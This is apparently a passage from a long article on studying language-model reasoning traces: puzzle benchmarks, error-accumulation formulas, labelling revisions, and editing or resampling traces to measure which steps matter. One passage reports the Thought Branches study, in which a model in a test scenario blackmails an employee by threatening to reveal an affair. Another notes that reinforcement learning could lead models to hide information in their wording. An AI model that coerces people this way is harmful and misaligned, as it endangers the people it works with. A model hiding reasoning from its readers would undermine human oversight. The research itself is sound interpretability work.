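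The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time.

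Output limits do less to explain why models fail on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Listing all 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the length problem by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks, though they made only ten attempts at each size.

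They also found that total token counts can be misleading. When a run ends at the first mistake, an early mistake gives a low total however hard the model was working. They therefore also measured tokens per request, which fell too on the puzzles that Gemini couldn't solve. They interpret this fall as the model recognizing that it can't solve the task, but the count shows only that the model wrote less.

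### Does a sudden failure mean that reasoning collapsed?

Small, steady errors can cause a sharp drop in accuracy that looks like the failure of a method. The table shows the chance of a perfect Tower of Hanoi solution if each move independently has a 99.9% chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
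| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors did not fit real results well. They proposed instead that small errors in attention build up over a long text until they push the model to a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to

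accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually with 200 runs at each length. In their Tower of Hanoi test, the prompt gave the model an exact rule for every move, so it didn't have to work out a plan. Accuracy still collapsed on long tasks, and the accuracy curve fitted the formula. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that supplying the method did not help, but they saw this as a weakness in following logical steps.

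The good fit supports the explanation based on accumulated errors, but Raju and Netrapalli measured only accuracy, not the attention itself. Another assumption about how the errors build up fitted about equally well. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a fixed error rate would not predict. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to look inside a model, as one mechanistic study of the Tower of Hanoi does.

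Later models can handle much larger puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models on nine puzzles at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the instances and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, with sharp drops at the hardest levels. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for block-stacking problems with more than 100 blocks. Two conventional planning programs, given 60 seconds per problem, failed or gave poor plans beyond about 25 blocks. But in a series of problems with up to 220 blocks, Gemini succeeded about 58% of the time and found an optimal plan in 21% of cases.

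These two studies date from April 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The 2025 models failed at a certain size under those test conditions, but that is no reason to think current models fail at the same size.

Bohnet and colleagues also used Gemini's token counts to investigate how it finds the right stack of blocks. The model might simulate the moves one by one in its trace, or its activations might represent the whole arrangement of blocks, letting it find the stack directly. They found evidence of simulation in the reasoning, but left open whether an internal representation of the arrangement also helps.

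### Summaries and the model's own account

A summary of a model's reasoning trace is a separate text and can leave out parts of the trace. If it omits a failed attempt, the reader can't tell that the model made one. Even a mention of "checking the result" doesn't show whether the check changed anything.

Asking the model how it solved a problem has a similar weakness. A plausible description of algebra may come from the many worked solutions in its training data rather than from the steps it took. Raju and Netrapalli note that models can easily state the correct algorithm for one of their tasks but make mistakes when they carry it out.

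Lawsen's reply relies partly on such an account. While solving a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle, one model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen concluded that models understand the solution and choose to cut it short. This may explain why the model's list of moves was incomplete, but it can't explain the runs in which a model made an illegal move after 40 steps. An investigator can test an account like this as a hypothesis, for example by asking for fewer moves, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did.

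### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

It is more reasonable to apply a result from an open-weight model to a closed one when the two have similar training and respond the same way to behavioural tests. Similar overall scores aren't enough, because the models should also do poorly on the same versions of a task, and their token counts should change in the same direction.

A model that behaves like a closed model on some tasks may differ from it on others. In Raju and Netrapalli's tests, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all followed the same formula on tasks such as reversing a list. On ordinary addition, DeepSeek-R1 and Flash still followed it, but Pro did not fit it at all. Pro fitted again when the researchers made it use one method for adding, which suggests that it had been switching methods as the numbers grew longer. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore have been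 a poor stand-in for Pro on addition, and so would Flash, even though it comes from the same company.

Two models can produce the same answers in different ways, so matching behaviour does not show that they use the same mechanism. A result from an open model studied in place of a closed one is therefore an inference about the open model and only a hypothesis about the closed one.

### Evaluators with inside access

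Some outsiders now have more access than the public interface gives. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

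Outside evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic can presumably see hidden traces, since the company's own staff study them. At OpenAI, access to hidden traces depends on the scope agreed with each evaluator. Readers of these evaluators' reports should check whether a finding comes from full traces, from activations or only from the model's behaviour. Other outsiders can't repeat work done on a hidden trace, and a redaction may remove the passage that supports the finding.

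## Labelling the steps of a reasoning trace and counting revisions

Many open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, show their full traces, so investigators can look for plans and corrections directly instead of inferring them from answers and token counts. But a single trace can run to 10,000 words, and anyone looking for an example of excellent self-correction or pointless hesitation will probably find one. Researchers therefore label every step, count the labels, and compare the counts with whether the answer was right. Some conclude from these counts that revision makes reasoning models accurate, and others that it shows a model's reasoning has gone wrong.

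### Splitting a trace and choosing labels

The investigator first has to decide what counts as a step. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) labels each sentence. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the line breaks in DeepSeek-R1's traces don't reliably match its units of reasoning, so it marks longer cycles, which typically end in a provisional answer. Short units show exactly where a revision happens, but they can split one correction into several.

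The labels often come from research on people. In the 1980s, the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld divided mathematical problem-solving into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), he developed the scheme from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud. Li and colleagues used eight labels based on his scheme. The table gives a simpler set of six.

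| Label | What the step does | Closest labels in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Restates the problem or works out its structure | Read, Analyze |
| Planning | Commits to an approach | Plan |
| Computing | Carries out the approach | Implement |
| Checking | Tests a result and keeps it | Verify |
| Backtracking | Withdraws a result or drops an approach | No single label |
| Concluding | States the final answer | Answer |

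Their other two labels are Explore, for tentative ideas ("maybe"), and Monitor, for remarks about progress ("this is getting messy").

People can label a few thousand sentences by hand and have a language model label the rest. Li and colleagues hand-labelled 7,067 sentences from answers to nine problems and tested four models against these labels. GPT-5 did best, matching the human label 86% of the time. Using a guidebook with definitions and examples, it labelled 410,991 sentences that 15 models had written while solving 100 problems.

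### Why counting "wait" gives a different answer

Here is an invented trace of a model counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.

| Line | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 3 or 5. | Setting up |
| 2 | I'll count the multiples of each and add them. | Planning |
| 3 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | Computing |
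| 4 | Wait, does 100 count? Yes, so 20 is right. | Checking |
| 5 | 33 + 20 = 53. | Computing |
| 6 | But this counts 15 and 30 twice, so 53 is too high. | Backtracking |
| 7 | I'll subtract the multiples of 15. | Planning |
| 8 | There are 6 of them, and 53 − 6 = 47. | Computing |
| 9 | Wait, let me list them: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. Yes, 6. | Checking |
| 10 | The answer is 47. | Concluding |

The word "wait" appears in lines 4 and 9, and both times the model confirms what it already had. The model reverses itself only in line 6, which doesn't contain the word. Counting "wait" therefore gives two revisions instead of the one found by counting reversals, and it leaves out line 6.

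Labellers could disagree about line 4, which briefly reopens the count of 20, so a guidebook has to settle such cases in advance. Here, a step counts as checking if it reopens a result and confirms it, and as backtracking only if it changes something.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, combined both methods. Their software first searched each trace for a cue from a long list, which includes "wait", "actually" and "scratch that". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had also made a material revision, such as switching method or correcting an earlier idea. Only traces with both counted as containing a shift, and unclear cases counted as having none. The invented trace would pass the search because of line 4. But the real correction begins with "but", which the rules exclude as a cue, so a strict judge could report no shift at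 all.

### How well labellers agree

The share of steps on which two labellers agree can be misleading when a label is rare. If both say "no shift" almost every time, they will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave GPT-4o five differently worded sets of instructions for labelling the traces from the same 500 problems. On traces from before training, the labels from the five versions matched 98.3% of the time, but κ was only 0.66, because chance alone would produce about 95% agreement.

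Human volunteers who labelled 20 traces agreed less, with pairs of them agreeing on about 70% of the traces (κ = 0.42). GPT-4o matched the volunteers' majority vote on 18 of the 20, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

The volunteers also used a narrower definition of a shift. They were told to count only a change of method, while GPT-4o was told to count a new candidate answer as well. In the earlier problem of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21, a model that moves from 5 and 5 to 3 and 7 has a new candidate but the same method, so GPT-4o would count a shift and the volunteers would not.

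Counts of planning steps deserve more caution than counts of checks. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's counts with a person's on 80 traces, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.98 for checking an answer and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for setting subgoals and 0.58 for working backwards from the goal, the two behaviours closest to planning.

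### The usual shape of a trace

Marjanović and colleagues studied 400 traces from DeepSeek-R1, 100 for each of four kinds of task. GPT-4o labelled the traces from human examples, and the researchers inspected the results. The traces usually had the same four stages. The model first restates the problem. It then works towards a first answer in what the study calls the bloom cycle, which is usually the longest. It reconsiders that answer in reconstruction cycles, then makes a final decision. The first and last stages each stayed about the same length across tasks, and the reconstruction cycles accounted for most of the difference in trace length.

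Many of these cycles repeat an earlier check, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In one grade-school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. The model quickly reached the correct total of 3 bolts, then questioned the meaning of "half that much" several times and got 3 each time. In a harder problem about seating eight people at a round table, it reached the correct answer, 720, in its first cycle. It then tried other approaches that gave 240 and 480, and was still comparing them after 20 cycles.

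Li and colleagues found a similar progression in mathematics. Analysis and planning fade gradually, computing peaks in the middle, and checking increases towards the end. Planning continues well beyond the opening lines, which fits what Marjanović and colleagues observed, that DeepSeek-R1 plans as it goes.

The next table shows how some of the models divided their text among four of the labels.

| Model | Average tokens | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
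|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9,250 | 30.8% | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,897 | 26.9% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 12,504 | 24.5% | 35.7% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B (not reasoning) | 700 | 22.8% | 45.6% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| o3-mini (visible answer only) | 1,027 | 31.9% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 4.7% |

QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B come from the same base model, but QwQ-32B, the reasoning version, uses far more of its text to explore and check. The figures for o3-mini look like those of a non-reasoning model because OpenAI hides its trace.

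The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and is hundreds of times smaller, but checking makes up a slightly larger share of its text. A model can evidently learn the form of careful reasoning without learning to reason as well as the model it learned from, so the share of text given to checking is a poor measure of ability.

What the model does after a tentative idea may matter more. In correct solutions, it more often commented on its progress or began a fresh analysis, while in incorrect ones it tended to carry on computing or stop.

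### The case that revision drives accuracy

Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning models do well because their traces resemble a conversation between people who disagree. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and four models without reasoning training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in each trace: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. In the invented trace, line 4 is an example of asking and answering a question, and line 6 is an example of setting perspectives against each other.

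On the same problems, and after adjusting for trace length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, to ask and answer questions repeatedly, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective repeatedly. These behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

Gemini also divided each trace among distinct voices and gave each one a personality. It found five in a chemistry solution, including a sceptical checker. When Kim and colleagues tested this method on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, Gemini assigned 82% of the words correctly with two speakers and 69% with four. This shows that Gemini can separate real speakers, but not that a trace contains distinct voices. They leave open whether the reasoning model simulates a group or a single mind arguing with itself.

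Their best evidence about accuracy comes from steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, they added a direction linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Steering raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made all four conversational behaviours more common.

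That is a large effect, but it may not come from conversation. Steering also added almost six checks per trace, and repeated attempts work well in Countdown because the model can immediately compare each total with the target. Steering in the opposite direction made all four behaviours less common, yet accuracy fell only to 23.8%. If conversation were the main source of accuracy, accuracy would probably have fallen further.

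Kim and colleagues also trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then applied reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model trained first on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy on Countdown, against 28% for one trained first on monologues. But the paper's sample dialogue includes a recalculation, while its sample monologue goes straight to the answer, so the benefit could come from training on examples of mistakes and recoveries, whether or not they involve several voices.

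### The case that revision signals instability

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested the popular idea that reasoning models have "aha moments", when they suddenly see a better approach. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and saved copies during training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. At each saved stage, the models attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random the output is. This produced just over a million traces.

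Shifts appeared in 6.31% of the traces and did not become more frequent with training. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.57% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without one. Only 1.79% of samples met a stricter definition of an aha moment, which requires that the model failed the problem at every earlier stage, rarely shifted on it before, and now does better when it shifts. The paper calls shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and rejects the idea that they are a built-in means of self-correction.

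Running each problem again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" had a different effect. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. The larger Qwen model gained 6 points in a smaller test, but the Llama model lost 4, so the benefit isn't reliable across models.

These were small models, and the mathematics prompt limited them to 750 tokens, which left little room to recover from a mistake. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. The paper's detailed results give a shift rate of about 5%, although its main text puts the rate at no more than 0.25%. Accuracy was 54% without a shift and 20% with one. Even the higher figure is surprisingly low, since DeepSeek reported 79.8% for the same model on the harder AIME competition. The test conditions probably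 cut the model's reasoning short, so these results are weak evidence about shifts in its normal, much longer traces.

### Early repairs and late clusters

When a model revises may matter more than whether it does. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with reasoning turned off, labelled each line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting. It also gave each line a backtracking score, where a low score might mean a routine check and a high score an abandoned approach. The researchers grouped backtracks into bursts if each began within 500 words of the one before.

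With a moderate threshold of 20 to 40, nearly all traces contained backtracking, including at least 93% of the correct ones. This is compatible with the 6.31% in *The Illusion of Insight*, which counted explicit changes of course in very short traces rather than moderate doubts in traces thousands of words long. A claim that a model "often" or "rarely" revises means little without the definition of revision and the length of the traces.

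On the 2024 problems, at the same threshold, correct and incorrect traces differed in when backtracks occurred and how often they clustered.

| Measure | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the first backtrack | About 2,000 words | About 3,000 words |
| Bursts with at least two backtracks, per trace | 1.8 to 1.9 | 4.7 to 4.8 |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth of the trace is a backtrack | 4% to 5% | 21% to 25% |

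Repeated backtracking near the end of a trace therefore suggests that the answer may be wrong, but an early backtrack does not. Incorrect traces also had more bursts in every other combination of model and dataset tested, though the difference was small in some.

Nobody checked the labels against a hand-labelled sample, and splitting the trace by line can exaggerate a burst of backtracking. In one example from the paper, the model writes that a result may be wrong, that it contradicts a theorem and that an earlier step may be at fault, then identifies that step. This is arguably one correction, but it counts as four backtracks because it takes up four lines.

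Length alone also predicts failure well. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that keeping only traces of up to 12,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 80.6%. A filter based on bursts reached 77.8% and discarded more traces. Bursts were more useful early on, because after 2,000 words a filter that included them could pick out some traces likely to fail without discarding every trace still running.

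### How difficulty distorts the comparison

Hard problems lead to more revision and more wrong answers, so revision can look harmful even if it helps on every problem. Suppose a model attempts one easy and one hard problem 100 times each.

| Problem | Correct with backtracking | Correct without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
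| Both together | 43 of 100 (43%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Traces with backtracking do better than traces without it on each problem but much worse overall, because most of them are attempts at the hard problem. Difficulty can also make revision look helpful. If reasoning models revise more on hard problems, and also outperform other models most on those problems, revision will seem to explain the advantage.

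Most of the gap between 2.57% and 16.44% in the main result of *The Illusion of Insight* reflects the choice of tasks. About 83% of the smallest model's traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, whether or not the trace contained a shift.

A within-problem comparison removes such differences by using only attempts at the same problem. The investigator samples many traces for each problem, calculates the difference in accuracy between those with and without a revision, and averages the differences. Problems that the model always or never solves contribute nothing. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used an equivalent regression that gives each problem its own baseline and also adjusts for temperature.

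| Model and task | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Raw difference | Within-problem difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.6% | 20.1% | +10.5 points | +3.3 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 66.1% | 28.2% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.7% | 28.2% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

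In mathematics, more than half of the apparent harm disappears, but some remains. The averages in *The Shape of Overthinking* pool different problems, so difficulty may also explain part of the late clustering. The study has 100 traces per problem, so it could check this by comparing traces of the same problem. Kim and colleagues compare different models on the same problems. They show that reasoning models write more conversational traces, but not whether a given model is more accurate when its traces are more conversational.

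Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from DeepSeek-R1 for each of 30 AIME problems and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. For many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. They suggest that in some of the longest traces the model never finds a workable approach, and that in others it reaches the right answer but then rejects it.

Even comparing traces from the same problem can't show what effect revision has, because a trace without mistakes has nothing to correct. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it makes no mistake and gets the right answer. In the other 40 it makes a mistake, which it revises in 20 attempts, and 8 of those 20 end with the right answer. Traces with a revision are then right 40% of the time (8 of 20) and traces without one 75% of the time (60 of 80), although revision never did any harm. A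 fair test would compare traces that contain the same mistake, some with the revision and some without. An investigator has to edit or resample the trace to produce them.

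## Editing and resampling a trace to find the steps that matter

An investigator can test what a single step does by keeping the text before it fixed, changing that step and letting the model continue. The table applies the four main interventions of this kind to the invented trace from the previous section, in which a model counts the numbers up to 100 divisible by 3 or 5, gets 53, writes that it has counted some numbers twice, and corrects the total to 47.

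| Intervention | Question it tests | In the counting trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short and forcing an answer | Would the model already give its final answer at this point? | Stop after "33 + 20 = 53" and add "The answer is" |
| Inserting an error | Does the model use the content of the step? | Change 33 to 43 and let the model continue |
| Paraphrasing | Does the exact wording matter? | Reword the first five lines and let the model continue |
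| Resampling | How does the step affect where the trace ends up? | Delete "But this counts 15 and 30 twice" and everything after it, and generate 100 new continuations |

### The original tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the first three on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, which was not a reasoning model in the current sense. They prompted it to think step by step, and its traces averaged four sentences.

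In the first test, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at each cut. Their score is 0 if the answer is the same wherever they cut, and higher the later the model settles on its answer. In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, the tested model continued from there, and the researchers scored the answers the same way.

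| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score after cutting | Score after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended heavily on its trace in algebra and hardly at all in school science. On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their traces.

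Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, so the researchers found no sign that the model was storing useful information in its choice of words. Reinforcement learning could change this, because it rewards any wording that leads to a right answer.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots, and accuracy was no higher than with no trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reuses this test with only three dots and counts a trace as faithful if the answer changes. But a changed answer shows only that the model depended on the trace, not that the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

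Later work on reasoning models has also found much text that seems unnecessary. *The termination circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B has settled its answer about halfway through the trace on most of the grade-school mathematics problems it solves. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that a 2025 paper by Weiyan Shi and other researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions.

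A step can have little measured effect because the trace repeats it elsewhere. If a model does the same calculation twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even though the model needs one of them. Forcing a model to answer right after a step can also mislead, because the model might have reached a different answer if it had continued. After "33 + 20 = 53", a model forced to answer would probably give 53, even if most full continuations would have reached 47.

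### What happens after an inserted error

A model is more likely to follow an inserted error on tasks it finds hard. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that had led Google's Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

| Set of problems | Model's normal accuracy | Continuations that ended in a wrong answer |
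|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors in GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, and those in the other two sets were misleading statements. To separate difficulty from the type of error, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those continuations went wrong. Misleading statements in the same problems caused wrong answers less than 25% of the time, so the type of error seems to matter too, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty.

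The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed fewer errors overall, and its results varied less with difficulty.

A model that reaches the right answer after an error may have ignored the altered step or read it and corrected it, so Jia and Mu's results don't establish their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. They used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the share of recoveries it labelled as silently bypassing the error ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. The rate of wrong answers didn't depend on these labels.

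Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked more closely at recoveries in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model added three-digit numbers in stages, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. The researchers changed one digit so that the second step began with 611 instead of 511, and checked whether the model wrote 641. Across five kinds of step, it followed the altered digit 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

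They then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand.

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Gave the right answer despite the wrong working | 13.3% |

In one continuation of the third kind, the model had to add 175 to 252, and the researchers had changed the first part of the sum to 252 + 500. The model then subtracted 325 and reached the correct answer, 427. It seems to have worked backwards from an answer it already had. The open corrections are harder to interpret, since the model may have checked the step or compared it with an answer computed internally.

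These results show a problem with scoring only the final answer, as Lanham and colleagues did. A model that reads a faulty step, corrects it and recalculates gives the same answer as one that never used the trace.

### How an edit can change what it measures

Text that an investigator writes or alters can put a model in a state it would never reach by itself. After "111 + 400 = 511", gpt-oss-20b would almost never continue with "611 + 30". The mismatch may lead the model to rely less on the altered number than it normally would, and the test will then understate how much the model uses its trace.

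Kang and colleagues tested this by controlling the model's attention pattern, which determines how much information each token draws from earlier ones. For the second of the three additions, the model followed the altered digit 21.1% of the time when its attention could adjust freely. The rate rose to 73.3% when the researchers imposed attention patterns recorded from unedited problems. It was 14.7% with patterns recorded from other edited problems, so imposing a fixed pattern does not by itself explain the rise.

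The model therefore seems to use the previous sum more in normal operation than a simple edit suggests. But it can do three-digit addition without a trace, so the effect may be different on problems that it can solve only with one.

Text in a trace is on-policy if the model would plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a test scenario where a model can blackmail an employee by threatening to reveal an affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other traces. For the on-policy ones, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences from the same point and picked those with the intended meaning.

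Handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail the employee, while some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion. Handwritten sentences had no effect there 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones, but both kinds changed the model's plan about equally often.

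Resampling reduces the mismatch because the model writes every word itself, in a context it produced. However, an investigator can test only sentences that the model is reasonably likely to write at that point. If the model almost never makes a particular mistake, even a large number of continuations may contain few or no examples of it.

### Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use resampling to measure the importance of a single sentence S. They keep everything before S and generate two groups of 100 continuations. In one group the model continues after S, and in the other it first writes a new sentence in place of S. They discard continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as S. To judge this, they use a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and count two sentences as different if the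 similarity between their lists is below the median for the whole dataset.

The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance(S) = D[answers with S replaced ‖ answers with S kept].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If an answer a has probability P(a) with S replaced and Q(a) with S kept, then

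D[P ‖ Q] = the sum over all answers of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

In the counting trace, S could be line 6, "But this counts 15 and 30 twice, so 53 is too high." Suppose the continuations end as follows.

| Continuations | Answer 47 | Answer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with line 6 kept | 90 (90%) | 10 (10%) |
| 100 with line 6 replaced, before discarding any | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| The 60 that remain after discarding sentences with the same meaning | 24 (40%) | 36 (60%) |

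The importance of line 6 is 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1), or about 0.75. Keeping all the continuations would lower it to 0.31, because in 40 of them the model made the same correction in other words. A routine line whose replacement changed the share of correct answers from 60% to 62% would score about 0.001.

Unlike counting revisions, this comparison is fair because both groups begin with the same mistaken total and differ only in the next sentence and what follows from it. The score measures the size of the effect but not its direction, so an investigator also has to check whether the sentence made correct answers more or less common.

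Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences in which the model planned or managed uncertainty, including by backtracking, affected the final answer more than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations.

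Interrupting the model and forcing it to answer gave a different ranking from resampling, with calculations having the largest effect. A calculation often changes what the model would answer if interrupted, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable. With resampling, the plan's measured effect includes the effects of the calculations it leads to.

One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, giving 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Accuracy in the resampled continuations fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and accuracy rose sharply. It later calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal, which takes 19 binary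 digits, and found the mistake in its earlier answer. Forcing the model to answer early did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, since the model had not yet done the conversion.

The study is good evidence that some planning sentences have large effects, but its evidence on backtracking is less specific. The category for managing uncertainty also includes expressions of confusion and proposals for another approach, so its high average doesn't show how much withdrawing a step matters on its own. The twenty traces also come from problems on which the model's success was uncertain, where one sentence can most easily change the outcome. Hu and colleagues describe research in which reflection during a trace mostly confirmed the existing answer. Both findings can be true if only a few checks change the answer.

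### Steps that return after removal

A model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. In the counting trace, it might replace line 6 with a routine remark and then correct the double counting in line 8. The original measure would understate the importance of the correction, because it still occurs.

Macar and colleagues remove a sentence, then remove it again each time its meaning reappears. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of removals needed before its meaning stops reappearing. They then calculate its importance from continuations in which no similar sentence occurs later in the trace.

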